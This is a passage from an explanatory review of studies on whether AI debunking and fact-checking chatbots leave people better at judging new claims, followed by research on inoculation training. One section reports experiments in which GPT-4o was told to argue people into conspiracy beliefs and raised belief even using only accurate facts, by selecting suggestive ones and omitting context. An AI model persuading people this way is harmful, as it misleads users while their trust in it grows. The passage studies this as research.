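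Rabb and colleagues had people rate both real and false conspiracies at the start and again a month later, so their data could provide a better test.

### The best evidence for building

The strongest case that a debunking conversation can improve later judgement comes from *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). In July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Pennsylvania, and the public knew almost nothing about his motives. Between 3 and 11 days later, the researchers recruited 789 American adults, 472 of whom suspected a conspiracy. Half of the participants were assigned to talk with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tried to talk them out of it. The others either discussed cats and dogs with the AI or read a list of 15 facts about the shooting.

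Among the people who suspected a conspiracy, belief in their own theory fell by about 7 points more after the debunking conversation than after the one about pets (0.38 standard deviations), and by 5.6 points more than after the list of facts.

This study is especially relevant to evaluation skill because of what the AI said. The AI had few facts to use, so it relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. In one conversation it warned against treating a lack of complete transparency as proof of a deliberate cover-up. A person could apply that rule to the next shocking event, when a fact about this gunman would be of little use.

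Two months later, a second gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. Starting four days after that, the researchers surveyed people from the first study, including 270 of those who had originally suspected a conspiracy. Treated participants had about half the odds of the control groups of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the new incident (odds ratio 0.52, 95% interval 0.31 to 0.84) and of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48).

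In an earlier abstract, the researchers described treated participants as half as likely to believe conspiracies about the second attempt. That overstates the result, because the reported figure of 0.52 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 50% of the control group had given the conspiratorial answer, 34% of the treated group would have done so, which is about a third lower. In the full paper, the researchers call the evidence for carry-over "suggestive".

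This was a good test in several ways. The event was new, the delay was long, and the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Adjusting for who came back made little difference. People answered without the debunking AI, but they'd had several days to read about the incident or ask another chatbot.

The survey's two questions were a weak test of skill at evaluating evidence, because neither required anyone to weigh evidence and neither had a clear right answer. The first gunman's motives were still unknown two years later, so it was not absurd to expect that the public would never learn the full truth about the second. The questions also included no true claims that an overly sceptical person might have rejected. Someone who had learned to wait for evidence would have given the less conspiratorial answers, but so would someone who had merely learned that conspiracy theories are disreputable.

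Greater trust in officials is a less likely explanation here, because the conversation did not significantly raise trust in the official account of the first shooting. But there was hardly any official account to trust at the time.

Even if people did learn a rule, they applied it to a very similar case, which is called near transfer. The second incident was another attempt on the same man's life, and the questions about hidden truth closely matched what the AI had discussed. The researchers also did not preregister the study (publish their analysis plan in advance).

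### The second study

The same researchers ran a larger, preregistered study in September 2025, after a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk. This time 1,042 participants suspected a conspiracy. The debunking conversation, now with Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowered belief by 7.5 points more than an unrelated conversation did. (In 34 conversations the AI wrongly insisted that nobody had murdered Kirk. Excluding these did not materially change the immediate results.)

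About two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot worshippers at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan and set fire to the building. The researchers surveyed 872 of the original believers about this attack. Treated participants were about as inclined as untreated ones to suspect a conspiracy, scoring 0.5 points lower on a 100-point scale (95% interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

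A second preregistered analysis looked more favourable. People whose belief about Kirk had fallen more during the first session were later less conspiratorial about the church attack, by 12% of the original change, and less conspiratorial in general, by 19%. The researchers treat this as suggestive because the analysis doesn't compare randomly assigned groups.

It may also arise because any one rating is a noisy measure of how conspiratorial a person is, so two ratings measure this better than one. The rating after the conversation would then help to predict later beliefs even if the conversation had changed nothing. The percentages did not differ significantly between the treatment and control groups, which is consistent with both this explanation and the researchers' own.

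Carry-over appeared after the Trump conversations but not after the Kirk ones, for several possible reasons. More was known about Kirk's killer, so the AI went back to relying mainly on facts, and facts about one killer don't help people judge a different attack. If that is the reason, an AI meant to build skill should spend more time on general rules. But the church attack was also much less like the original event, fewer people suspected a conspiracy about it, and the survey questions were different. The Trump result could also be due to chance. An experiment that randomly varied what the AI talked about could settle whether general rules carry over better, and the researchers suggest varying the AI's strategies in future work.

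For now, the Kirk study deserves more weight because it had over three times as many people at follow-up and a plan fixed in advance. The two studies leave open the possibility that a debunking conversation helps people judge a very similar event, but they provide little evidence that it helps with a different one.

### The same conversation in reverse

If people changed their minds in these conversations because they weighed the evidence well, it should be harder for an AI to argue them into a false belief than out of one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers then told GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to argue for or against it.

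In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.7. The difference in size was not significant. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results, with a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9, so its safeguards had made little difference. (OpenAI has since released much newer models, which may behave differently.)

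Debunking did have one advantage, in that large shifts in belief were more common. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of people who heard the case for it. Even so, participants thought the AI promoting the conspiracy made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more among the people the AI had misled.

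Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell after the AI argued against one theory and rose after it argued for one. This makes it harder to interpret the spillover from debunking as better reasoning, because the same interpretation would imply that people who heard the case for a conspiracy became worse at reasoning within a few minutes. A simpler explanation is that both conversations changed how plausible conspiracies in general seemed, although the two shifts could have different causes.

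The researchers found two ways to limit the harm. After the misleading conversation, they told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. That is a strong result, but the correction came immediately and covered exactly what the first AI had got wrong. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life seldom get such a correction. The researchers also did not test whether participants were any better at spotting the next misleading argument.

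The other remedy was to instruct GPT-4o to use only accurate information. With that instruction, it still lowered belief by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and often argued against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. This remedy protects people by changing the AI, and users can't easily check what instructions a chatbot has received.

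Accuracy did not fully protect people either. In each of the three experiments, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by an average of 8 points or more. The AI could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Looking up each fact would not expose such an argument. People would have to ask what the AI had left out, and the experiments did not teach them to do that.

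### Questions in place of facts

A chatbot could instead ask people to examine their own reasons, so that they do at least some of the work themselves. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. In street epistemology, one person asks another how they came to hold a belief and whether their method is reliable, without arguing against the belief. The chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and then discussed their reservations about it, without introducing any facts of its own.

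All the participants had some doubt about their theory, rating their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10. Their belief fell after the chatbot conversation, but it also fell among people who reflected on their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly, so the chatbot had no clear advantage over a written prompt to think again. People who were most prone to seeing conspiracies in general did not change their beliefs significantly with any method.

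This seems to conflict with *Just the facts*, in which an AI without counterevidence had no effect. One possible reason is that asking people about their doubts works better than pressing them to change their minds without evidence. Another is that Meyer and colleagues selected people with fairly high ratings and measured change from those ratings, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be lower the next time.

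Meyer and colleagues also asked some people to reflect on their reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Belief in these claims fell about as much as belief in conspiracy theories did. That looks like response bias again, and the researchers warn that reflection could weaken true beliefs as well as false ones.

Still, it can be reasonable to lose confidence in a true belief. Someone who has no good reason to think that spicy food helps the metabolism is right to become less sure of it, even if the belief is true. To show that questioning improves judgement, researchers would have to find that people lose more confidence in beliefs they hold for bad reasons than in those they hold for good ones.

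## Experiments that take the AI away and test new claims

The debunking studies mostly measured what people believed about the claim they had discussed, or about conspiracies in general. Three experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring evaluation skill. In each, people checked some claims with an AI and later judged new claims without it. None found that this practice made people better at judging new claims. In one, unaided accuracy fell over a month. The study could not show that AI erodes the skill, mainly because everyone in it used the AI, but several news stories presented the fall as proof that it does.

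### The month-long MIT study

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2026) followed 67 American and British adults through three online sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with an image, and an AI had generated the fakes. Participants then discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which searched the web, argued against wrong answers and confirmed right ones. They judged those items again, then judged four new items alone.

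The chatbot was good at correcting people. Accuracy on the items they discussed rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they started with a wrong one, and kept it in 99% of those they started with a right one.

Their accuracy without the chatbot did not improve. The table shows how it changed between the first session and the last. (The lower three intervals are rough calculations from the paper's statistics.)

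| Unaided judgements | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of session, before using the AI | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| End of session, after using the AI | −15.3 points | −24 to −7 |
| End of session, fake items only | about −26 points | −37 to −15 |
| End of session, real items only | about −3 points | −15 to +9 |

The score at the start of a session is the better measure of lasting skill, because when people returned in weeks 2 and 4, they had gone two weeks without this chatbot. If the earlier conversations had taught them something general, this score should have risen. It fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .127), and the interval runs from a substantial loss to a small gain.

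By the end of a session, people had spent much of 40 minutes discussing news items, so tiredness could have lowered their scores. Tiredness would affect every session, but people may also have made less effort the third time than the first. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI explains at least part of the steeper fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, but if we treat them as independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −3.5 to 20.5, so they may not really differ.

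Each person also judged only two new fakes at the end of each session, so the 26-point drop is based on at most 134 judgements in each of weeks 0 and 4. Accuracy could have fallen without any change in people's skill if the later fakes were harder to spot, although random selection of items makes this less likely. Of the 105 people who enrolled, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks.

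People may instead have become more inclined to call everything real, a response bias that would have raised accuracy on real items and lowered it on fakes. Accuracy on real items did not rise, which suggests that discernment got worse, but the interval includes a rise of up to 9 points.

Rani and colleagues do not say whether people could search the web during the unaided tests. One participant reported learning from the chatbot to check whether several credible sources carried a story. That is a good rule, but it doesn't help someone who has only a headline and an image.

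The bigger problem is that nobody did the same task for a month without AI, which Rani and colleagues list among the study's limitations.

### How the result became a story about erosion

MIT's own publicity overstated the result. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says people's unaided performance had fallen by 15 points by week four "compared to before the study started", but that figure compares two tests people took straight after using the AI, one in week 0 and one in week 4. The only scores from before anyone had used the AI come from the start of the first session. The matching scores in week 4 were 6.8 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

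Conner-Simons, in *Your brain on AI*, makes the same mistake, writing that people became 15% worse at identifying fake news without AI than before. The headline "AI Is Making Us Worse at Spotting Lies", which the MIT Media Lab lists among its press coverage, goes further. By contrast, Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification* opens with a fair summary, that AI may not help users build lasting skills. The MIT Media Lab's own project page, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, correctly separates the lack of improvement from the decline straight after AI use.

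The stronger claim in the press comes from the paper itself. The abstract says that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, and the conclusion repeats this without the "may". The full title, which ends "but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills", is much better supported.

MIT News also reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined. The researchers had sorted people into five types based on their written answers, and 27% came to say that the AI had taught them something. But the decline is an average over all 67 participants, so these people may not have got worse. The types are also not clearly separated, since the paper uses much the same answers from one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism towards the AI and growing dependence on it. MIT News quotes this person as an example of dependence.

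### What a comparison group adds

Churina and colleagues ran a study with the comparison group that the MIT study lacked. They randomly assigned 640 American adults to three groups. Two groups used Althea, an AI fact-checking system. One used a summary version, which began with a verdict and the evidence for it. The other used an exploratory version, in which people could examine a claim's source, existing fact-checks, further evidence and opposing arguments in any order, and were prompted for their view after each. The third group read unrelated news.

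The claims came from professional fact-checks and recent rumours. One true claim was that the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling J. K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. People could answer that a claim was supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked claims for themselves.

| Group | First session | Ten days later, same claims | Ten days later, new claims |
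| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Althea, summary | 84% | 58% | 61% |
| Althea, exploratory | 84% | 58% | 59% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 49% | 61% |
| Own search (recruited later) | 73% | not tested | 77% |

In the first session, people using Althea were about 25 points more accurate than people who had read the news. Ten days later, without Althea, they were no more accurate than the news readers on claims that were new to both groups. The estimated epistemic transfer effect (how much AI practice changes later unaided accuracy on new claims) is −0.6 points for the summary version and −2.7 for the exploratory one. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives each estimate a margin of about 8 points either way. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

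Even the gains on the original claims mostly faded. Among people who came back after ten days, the summary group's lead over the news readers had shrunk from 27 points to 8, and the exploratory group's from 26 to 9. About a third of the advantage remained, whereas the first debunking dialogues about conspiracy theories showed no significant rebound after two months. One likely reason is that each of those dialogues dealt with a single belief that the person had chosen and explained, while Churina's participants dealt with several claims that the researchers had chosen, in sessions with a median length of 14 minutes.

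The confidence ratings are more reassuring, because Althea does not seem to have left people overconfident. Straight after using it, people were more confident than the news readers, but they were also more accurate. Ten days later, their confidence had fallen back to the news readers' level, and they had lost most of their advantage in accuracy. The researchers measured confidence only on the repeated claims, however.

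Churina and colleagues also report that people in the exploratory group kept up more of their checking habits. This claim is hard to assess because the study measured only the size of the change in those habits since the first session, not its direction, so a large value could equally mean that the habits had disappeared. Using a wider range of checking strategies in the first session did not predict better accuracy later.

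### The people who searched for themselves

The group that had checked claims without Althea scored 77% on the new claims, almost 16 points more than any other group. If practice without AI caused the higher score, this result would be the best evidence so far that AI help deprives people of useful practice. Churina and colleagues favour this explanation, citing research showing that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves.

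However, the difference may have other causes, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to this group along with the others. The group resembled the others in age, gender, education and party, but it was not given the test they took of cognitive reflection (the tendency to think past a tempting wrong answer). In the three-country study discussed below, people who did well on such a test were also better at telling true claims from false ones.

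Only 46% of the self-search group came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who returned had been more accurate in the first session than those who didn't (76% against 71%), though not significantly. Churina and colleagues tried a deliberately harsh correction, removing enough of the group's top scorers to make up for its higher dropout. The group's average then fell to between 63% and 67%, depending on the comparison, which was still higher than the other groups' averages but no longer significantly so.

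The 77% is also odd, because the same people had scored 76% in the first session, when they could search the whole web. If searching helped them then, losing it should have lowered their score. The new claims may have been easier, since the news readers also did better on them than on the repeated claims. The group may have been better informed from the start. Or some people may have kept searching, since they took the test online and the researchers had told them ten days earlier to use any website they liked.

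The instructions in the first session also allowed "any websites, tools, or strategies", so participants could use chatbots. In interviews Churina and colleagues held while developing Althea, people checking claims on their own often turned to a chatbot. The researchers did not record which sources the self-search group used. The study therefore compares people given a particular AI system with people who chose their own tools, which may have included ChatGPT.

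A gain this large from one session would be surprising anyway, and Churina and colleagues cite research in which searching online made people more likely to believe false claims. The result is a good reason to run a randomised experiment on self-directed checking, but it is weak evidence about how much people lose by using an AI.

### Asking instead of telling

One natural explanation for these results is that the chatbots told people too much, and that a chatbot that asked questions would teach them more. The MIT study seems to support this. Rani and colleagues had an AI label each conversation for 21 strategies, such as asking guided questions, and then looked at how the strategies correlated with accuracy on fake items. Guided questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy on the new items afterwards (r = 0.29, p = .047). Danry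 told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn.

The correlations are too weak to support that advice. With 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, there were up to 63 correlations, and about three would reach significance by chance alone. One kind of question, asking people how confident they were, was correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42), a stronger correlation than the one for guided questions.

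People's accuracy may also have influenced the chatbot's use of guided questions, rather than the reverse. Guided questions correlated most strongly (r = 0.46) with the accuracy of the judgements people made before the conversation in each session. Some of those judgements came from the first session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, so its questions cannot have improved them. The chatbot was instructed to argue with people who had answered wrongly and reinforce those who had answered correctly, so people who were already good at the task would have had different conversations whether or not the questions taught them anything.

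Experiments that assign people to different designs provide better evidence. In the Althea study, the exploratory version did no better than the summary version on new claims. But this was not a clean test of withholding the answer, because people could still find a verdict to copy. In the example conversation Churina and colleagues print, Althea gives a provisional decision along the way and reports a professional fact-checker's rating of the claim.

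Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues ran a more direct test in the United States, India and Singapore (*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, 2026). They showed people genuine photographs with false captions. One photograph, of a 2020 parade in Ohio, appeared with a claim about how many Amish voters had registered in Pennsylvania in 2024. A chatbot took some people through five steps, from comparing the image with the caption to checking the source and weighing the evidence. It asked questions along the way and gave its verdict only at the end. Other groups received links to sources, a written explanation or no correction.

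The main comparison, between the chatbot and no correction, included about 2,200 people. Of the three kinds of correction, the chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, but the gain was tiny. On a scale from 1 to 5, chatbot users averaged 3.27 and people who received no correction averaged 3.21, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.097). Althea's immediate effect was about ten times as large in standard deviations. All three kinds of correction also made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

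A week later, none of the groups had a lasting advantage. The chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 points relative to the group without a correction, which was not quite significant (p = .09), while the groups given links or written explanations showed almost no relative change. Jaidka and colleagues interpret the fall as a real decline specific to the chatbot. But most of it may be the loss of a small initial gain. The chatbot group had started 0.06 points ahead, so a relative fall of 0.10 would leave it only about 0.04 points behind, although this is approximate because not everyone returned.

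The decline on the main measure was largest in India (a relative change of −0.16, p = .075), similar in Singapore (−0.15, p = .24) and near zero in the United States (−0.01, p = .94). A formal test found no evidence that the countries differed (p = .77), so the contrast between them deserves little weight.

One result for India looks stronger. When the researchers used only each person's last false item from the first session as the baseline, the relative decline was 0.53 points (p < .001). Jaidka and colleagues describe this result as well powered, but they calculated power from the observed effect, which adds no information beyond the p-value. A baseline of one item is also noisy. On the same measure, the Indian groups that received links or a written explanation fell by about 0.25 points.

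The new claims are the best test of whether skill transfers. In India, the decline was about as large on new claims as on repeated ones, which may mean the chatbot made people slightly worse at judging new claims. In Singapore, the decline appeared only on repeated claims. In a further analysis of claims from later in the follow-up session, the chatbot's estimated effect was a small harm in India, almost nothing in Singapore and a benefit in the US. None of these estimates was statistically significant.

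So a chatbot that asked questions did not produce transfer, and its conversations suggest one reason why. When it asked an Indian participant why the image matched the caption, the participant replied "Yeah right", and the chatbot thanked them and moved on. An American participant gave similarly vague answers until the chatbot itself pointed out that the state and the year were wrong. In terms of Verification Learning Theory, these two people made few checks of their own. A human tutor would probably have noticed that they were not following and tried something else. The study shows that scripting questions is not enough, but we can't tell from it what would happen with a chatbot that insisted on a real answer.

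Trattner's study of 552 adults, described earlier, did require people in its evidence-first group to commit themselves, yet about eight days later they did, if anything, worse on new claims than the answer-first group. Suppose the answer-first group was right 65% of the time. The odds ratio would then put the evidence-first group at about 59%, with an interval from 54% to 65%, which leaves almost no room for a benefit from the evidence-first design.

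The two designs in that study differed in more than the order of events, because people in the evidence-first group could also revise their answers and received feedback differently. Trattner warns that a required first judgement does not prove that anyone has read the evidence. Still, the exploratory version of Althea, the five-step chatbot and the evidence-first AI all required more work from people than the designs they were compared with, and none of them led to better judgement of new claims about a week later. This counts somewhat against the idea that a chatbot can teach this skill just by making people do more of the work. Learning it may take more practice than a single session provides.

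### A gain straight after practice

One experiment did find that AI explanations helped people judge new claims. *Beyond Detection* (2025) describes a system in which AI models debate a claim, citing evidence, and people read the resulting explanation. After the main task, participants judged ten new claims, half of them true, seeing only the text of each claim. People who had read the AI's explanations got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% in a control group. People who had read fact-checks from Snopes, a professional fact-checking site, did best, with a reported 78.6%.

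People who had read the AI's explanations were better than the control group at recognising both false claims (81.6% against 73.2%) and true ones (70.2% against 60.6%), so the gain does not look like response bias. Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives a d′, which measures the ability to tell true claims from false ones, of 1.43 for the AI group and 0.89 for the control group. The values of c, which measures a general tendency to call claims false, are almost identical.

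The weakness is that participants took the test straight after the task, when they would still have been alert to the kinds of mistake they had just read about. The experiments on guided movement and rereading showed that an advantage at that point can disappear or reverse within days. Churina and colleagues tested new claims only after ten days, so we cannot tell whether Althea's users forgot what they had learned or never learned it. The difference matters for design because people who forget a rule may need only reminders, while people who never learned it need a better explanation.

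The good result for Snopes suggests that people can learn something from reading a few well-written fact-checks. If so, the benefit may come from the quality of the explanation, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Little transfer, but no proven loss

The main evidence against transfer comes from the Althea study and the three-country study, because both used random assignment, a delay and a group that received no correction. Neither found a benefit. The Althea results make it unlikely that one session raised later accuracy by more than about 7 points with the summary version or 5 points with the exploratory one. Smaller gains are still possible and would be worth having, especially if they built up over months of use.

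The case for a loss of skill is weaker. The MIT study followed people over time but had no group without AI. The Althea study had such a group but tested the new claims only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's skill declined. In the three-country study, the evidence of harm on new claims comes from one country and is mostly not statistically significant.

Participants in these experiments also used the AI very little. Even in the MIT study, they discussed only twelve items in a month, and in the other studies they practised in a single session. Twelve conversations are unlikely to destroy a skill built up over years, and a 14-minute session gives people little chance to acquire one. People who ask a chatbot about several claims every day might gain or lose much more, but we can't tell from these studies which.

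The models have also improved a great deal since these experiments. A more accurate chatbot would presumably have helped people more while they were using it, but it is unclear whether it would have taught them more. If the accuracy paradox is real, it might have taught them less.

AI correction could also erode skill in the other sense, by leaving people worse at evaluating evidence than they would have been if they had checked claims themselves. The only estimate of this for new claims comes from the Althea study's self-search group, and it is unreliable for the reasons given above. Trattner's study should provide a better one, because it randomly assigned a third group to practise with sources and no AI. The framework paper compares only the two AI groups at the delayed test and leaves the wider analysis to a separate manuscript.

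## Inoculation and media-literacy training: can the skill be taught at all?

AI corrections may have produced little transfer because of how the AI taught, or because evaluation skill is hard to teach by any method. Psychologists and teachers have tried for decades to teach it without AI, and their results give some idea of what to expect from a chatbot. A term of lessons has improved children's judgement of new claims for at least a year. Researchers still dispute whether a short game or video does more than make people suspicious.

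### From single beliefs to techniques

In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He found these easy to undermine, because people had never had to defend them. His remedy copied vaccination. People first read a weak argument against the belief along with a refutation, and this helped them resist a stronger attack later. Komissarov (2026) recounts in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that this method protected them better than giving them extra reasons for holding the belief. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation against Misinformation*, trace the modern research to this "vaccine for brainwash".

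An inoculation has three parts: a warning that someone may try to mislead people, a weakened example of how, and a refutation that explains what is wrong with the example. According to Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, the warning is meant to motivate people, and the example and refutation are meant to make them able to resist.

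McGuire's method protected one belief at a time. Newer versions teach people about manipulation techniques, because refuting a vaccine rumour doesn't help them judge a later rumour about an election, even though both may rely on fear or on hints that experts are hiding something. In *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news site for about 15 minutes and gains followers by using six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and attacks on opponents.

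Videos reach more people. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Viewers became better at recognising these techniques in six randomised studies with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. Komissarov puts the cost of the YouTube campaign at about five cents a view.

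These techniques concern how someone presents a claim, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. Learning to spot them would not have helped the woman with the sports drink, since an advertisement can cite a trial in athletes without frightening anyone or attacking an opponent. True stories also use these techniques. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites research finding that reputable newspapers' coverage of COVID-19 was highly polarised, and polarisation is one of the six techniques the game teaches players to distrust.

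A reader who rejects every story that appeals to emotion may reject more true stories than false ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, found emotional appeals in about 65% of 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of which were false or misleading. Suppose that false stories use them at that rate, that 30% of true stories do too (an invented figure), and that 90 of every 100 stories she reads are true. Those 100 stories will include 27 emotional ones that are true and 6 or 7 that are false. If she rejects every emotional story, about four in five of her rejections will be wrong.

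### Better judgement or more suspicion

Early studies of *Bad News* reported that players believed false headlines less after the game. For example, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, concluded that the game protected players against falsehoods that had gone viral. Signal detection analysis gave less favourable results. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a reanalysis of their first experiment, with 1,216 players, in which discernment rose by 0.02 standard deviations and the tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.37.

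Graham, Skov and colleagues, an independent team, found the same pattern in 353 Canadian undergraduates (*Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, 2023).

In one apparent exception, a study of 1,002 people in India, discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations after the game. But everyone rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and gave about half of them the two sets in reverse order. Discernment did not improve. It was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The repeat was much smaller, and each test had only two true headlines, so it could easily have missed a slight improvement.

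Proponents of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. This is the best evidence in favour of inoculation. However, Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data came from the proponents' own research group. Pooling the experiments does not remove any flaw the studies share, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise.

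A rival meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion. It pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more inclined to call things false, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment, which suggests that some of them already had skill they weren't using.

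Making people more suspicious would be a poor result of training, because they are already too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People told true news from false quite well, and they more often erred by doubting true news than by believing false news. In their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay still consider it an open question whether training helps people tell true news from false or just makes them sceptical.

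I think the proponents have shown that people can learn to recognise the techniques. They have not yet shown that this makes people much better at telling what is true.

### Recognising a technique without using it

In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning to spot manipulation also helps people judge whether news is true. They note that earlier studies had mostly used invented posts that made no true or false claim, so participants could do well just by spotting manipulative wording. In five studies with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real true and false news and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

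Discernment did improve when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a brief reminder to think about whether something is true. It improved because people believed more of the true headlines, so the prompt may have stopped them from treating emotional wording as proof of a lie.

An accuracy prompt can be as simple as asking someone to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains that such prompts work because people share false stories partly when they aren't thinking about accuracy. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* reports 20 American experiments in which prompts made people less willing to share false headlines. In the studies that included attention checks, the prompts had no significant effect on the participants who failed most of them, about a third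 of the total.

A prompt teaches no rule, so when it works, it does so by helping people notice that a rule applies. Trattner considers noticing this unprompted the hardest step, and people scrolling through social media get no such prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation in that setting and found that it had limited effectiveness (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

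### Adding feedback

The game *Bad News* rewards players for producing misinformation but gives them little practice at judging it. Leder and colleagues added that practice. In their first experiment, 191 people played the game and then rated 12 new posts. Half of them also had to name the technique each post used, and learned after each post whether it was real and whether they had judged it correctly.

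A week later, everyone rated a different set of 12 posts without feedback. The feedback group had lowered their ratings of misinformation by about 0.6 standard deviations more than people who had only played the game, and raised their ratings of real news by about 1.0 more, the pattern expected if discernment had improved.

Only three of the 12 posts were real, and participants had seen all 12 before the game. The feedback also praised only very high or very low ratings, which could have taught people to give more extreme answers. A second experiment, in which 312 people completed both parts, included simpler feedback that told people only whether they were right. A week later, accuracy had again improved for both kinds of post.

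Other results are less encouraging. When Leder and colleagues added feedback exercises to the public version of *Bad News*, the gains in discernment were tiny, at 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations in the reanalysis. The rival meta-analysis found no significant benefit from feedback. *Re-examining the bad news game* lists an experiment with 282 Americans in which people who practised sorting real and fake headlines with feedback did no better than those who played *Bad News* or did nothing. The people who practised sorting had to work out the differences from examples, whereas Leder's participants first learned the names of six techniques. Feedback combined with named techniques may help more than feedback alone, though nobody has tested this directly.

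### How quickly the effect fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 participants for about a month in five experiments. Some received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, relative to people who had no inoculation.

| Inoculation | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
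| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not listed | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The rows measure different things. The text protected one belief, that scientists agree about climate change, against a misleading petition, so its result is closer to a retained correction than to transfer. The figures for the game come only from ratings of misinformation, so they include any general rise in suspicion. The video figures are a fairer test because they show how well people distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones, but they don't show whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

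The video's effect was also less stable than it appears in the table. Maertens and colleagues say in their discussion that, without a booster, the effects of games and videos were no longer significant within two weeks, although the video's effect was still significant after 29 days in their last and largest experiment.

The most effective booster was a second video that repeated how to spot emotional manipulation. A booster that only reminded people of the threat from misinformation did little. People who remembered more of the original lesson tended to benefit from it for longer. Answering test questions also seemed to strengthen the effect, as we would expect from the experiments on recalling and rereading passages.

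### Lessons on judging evidence

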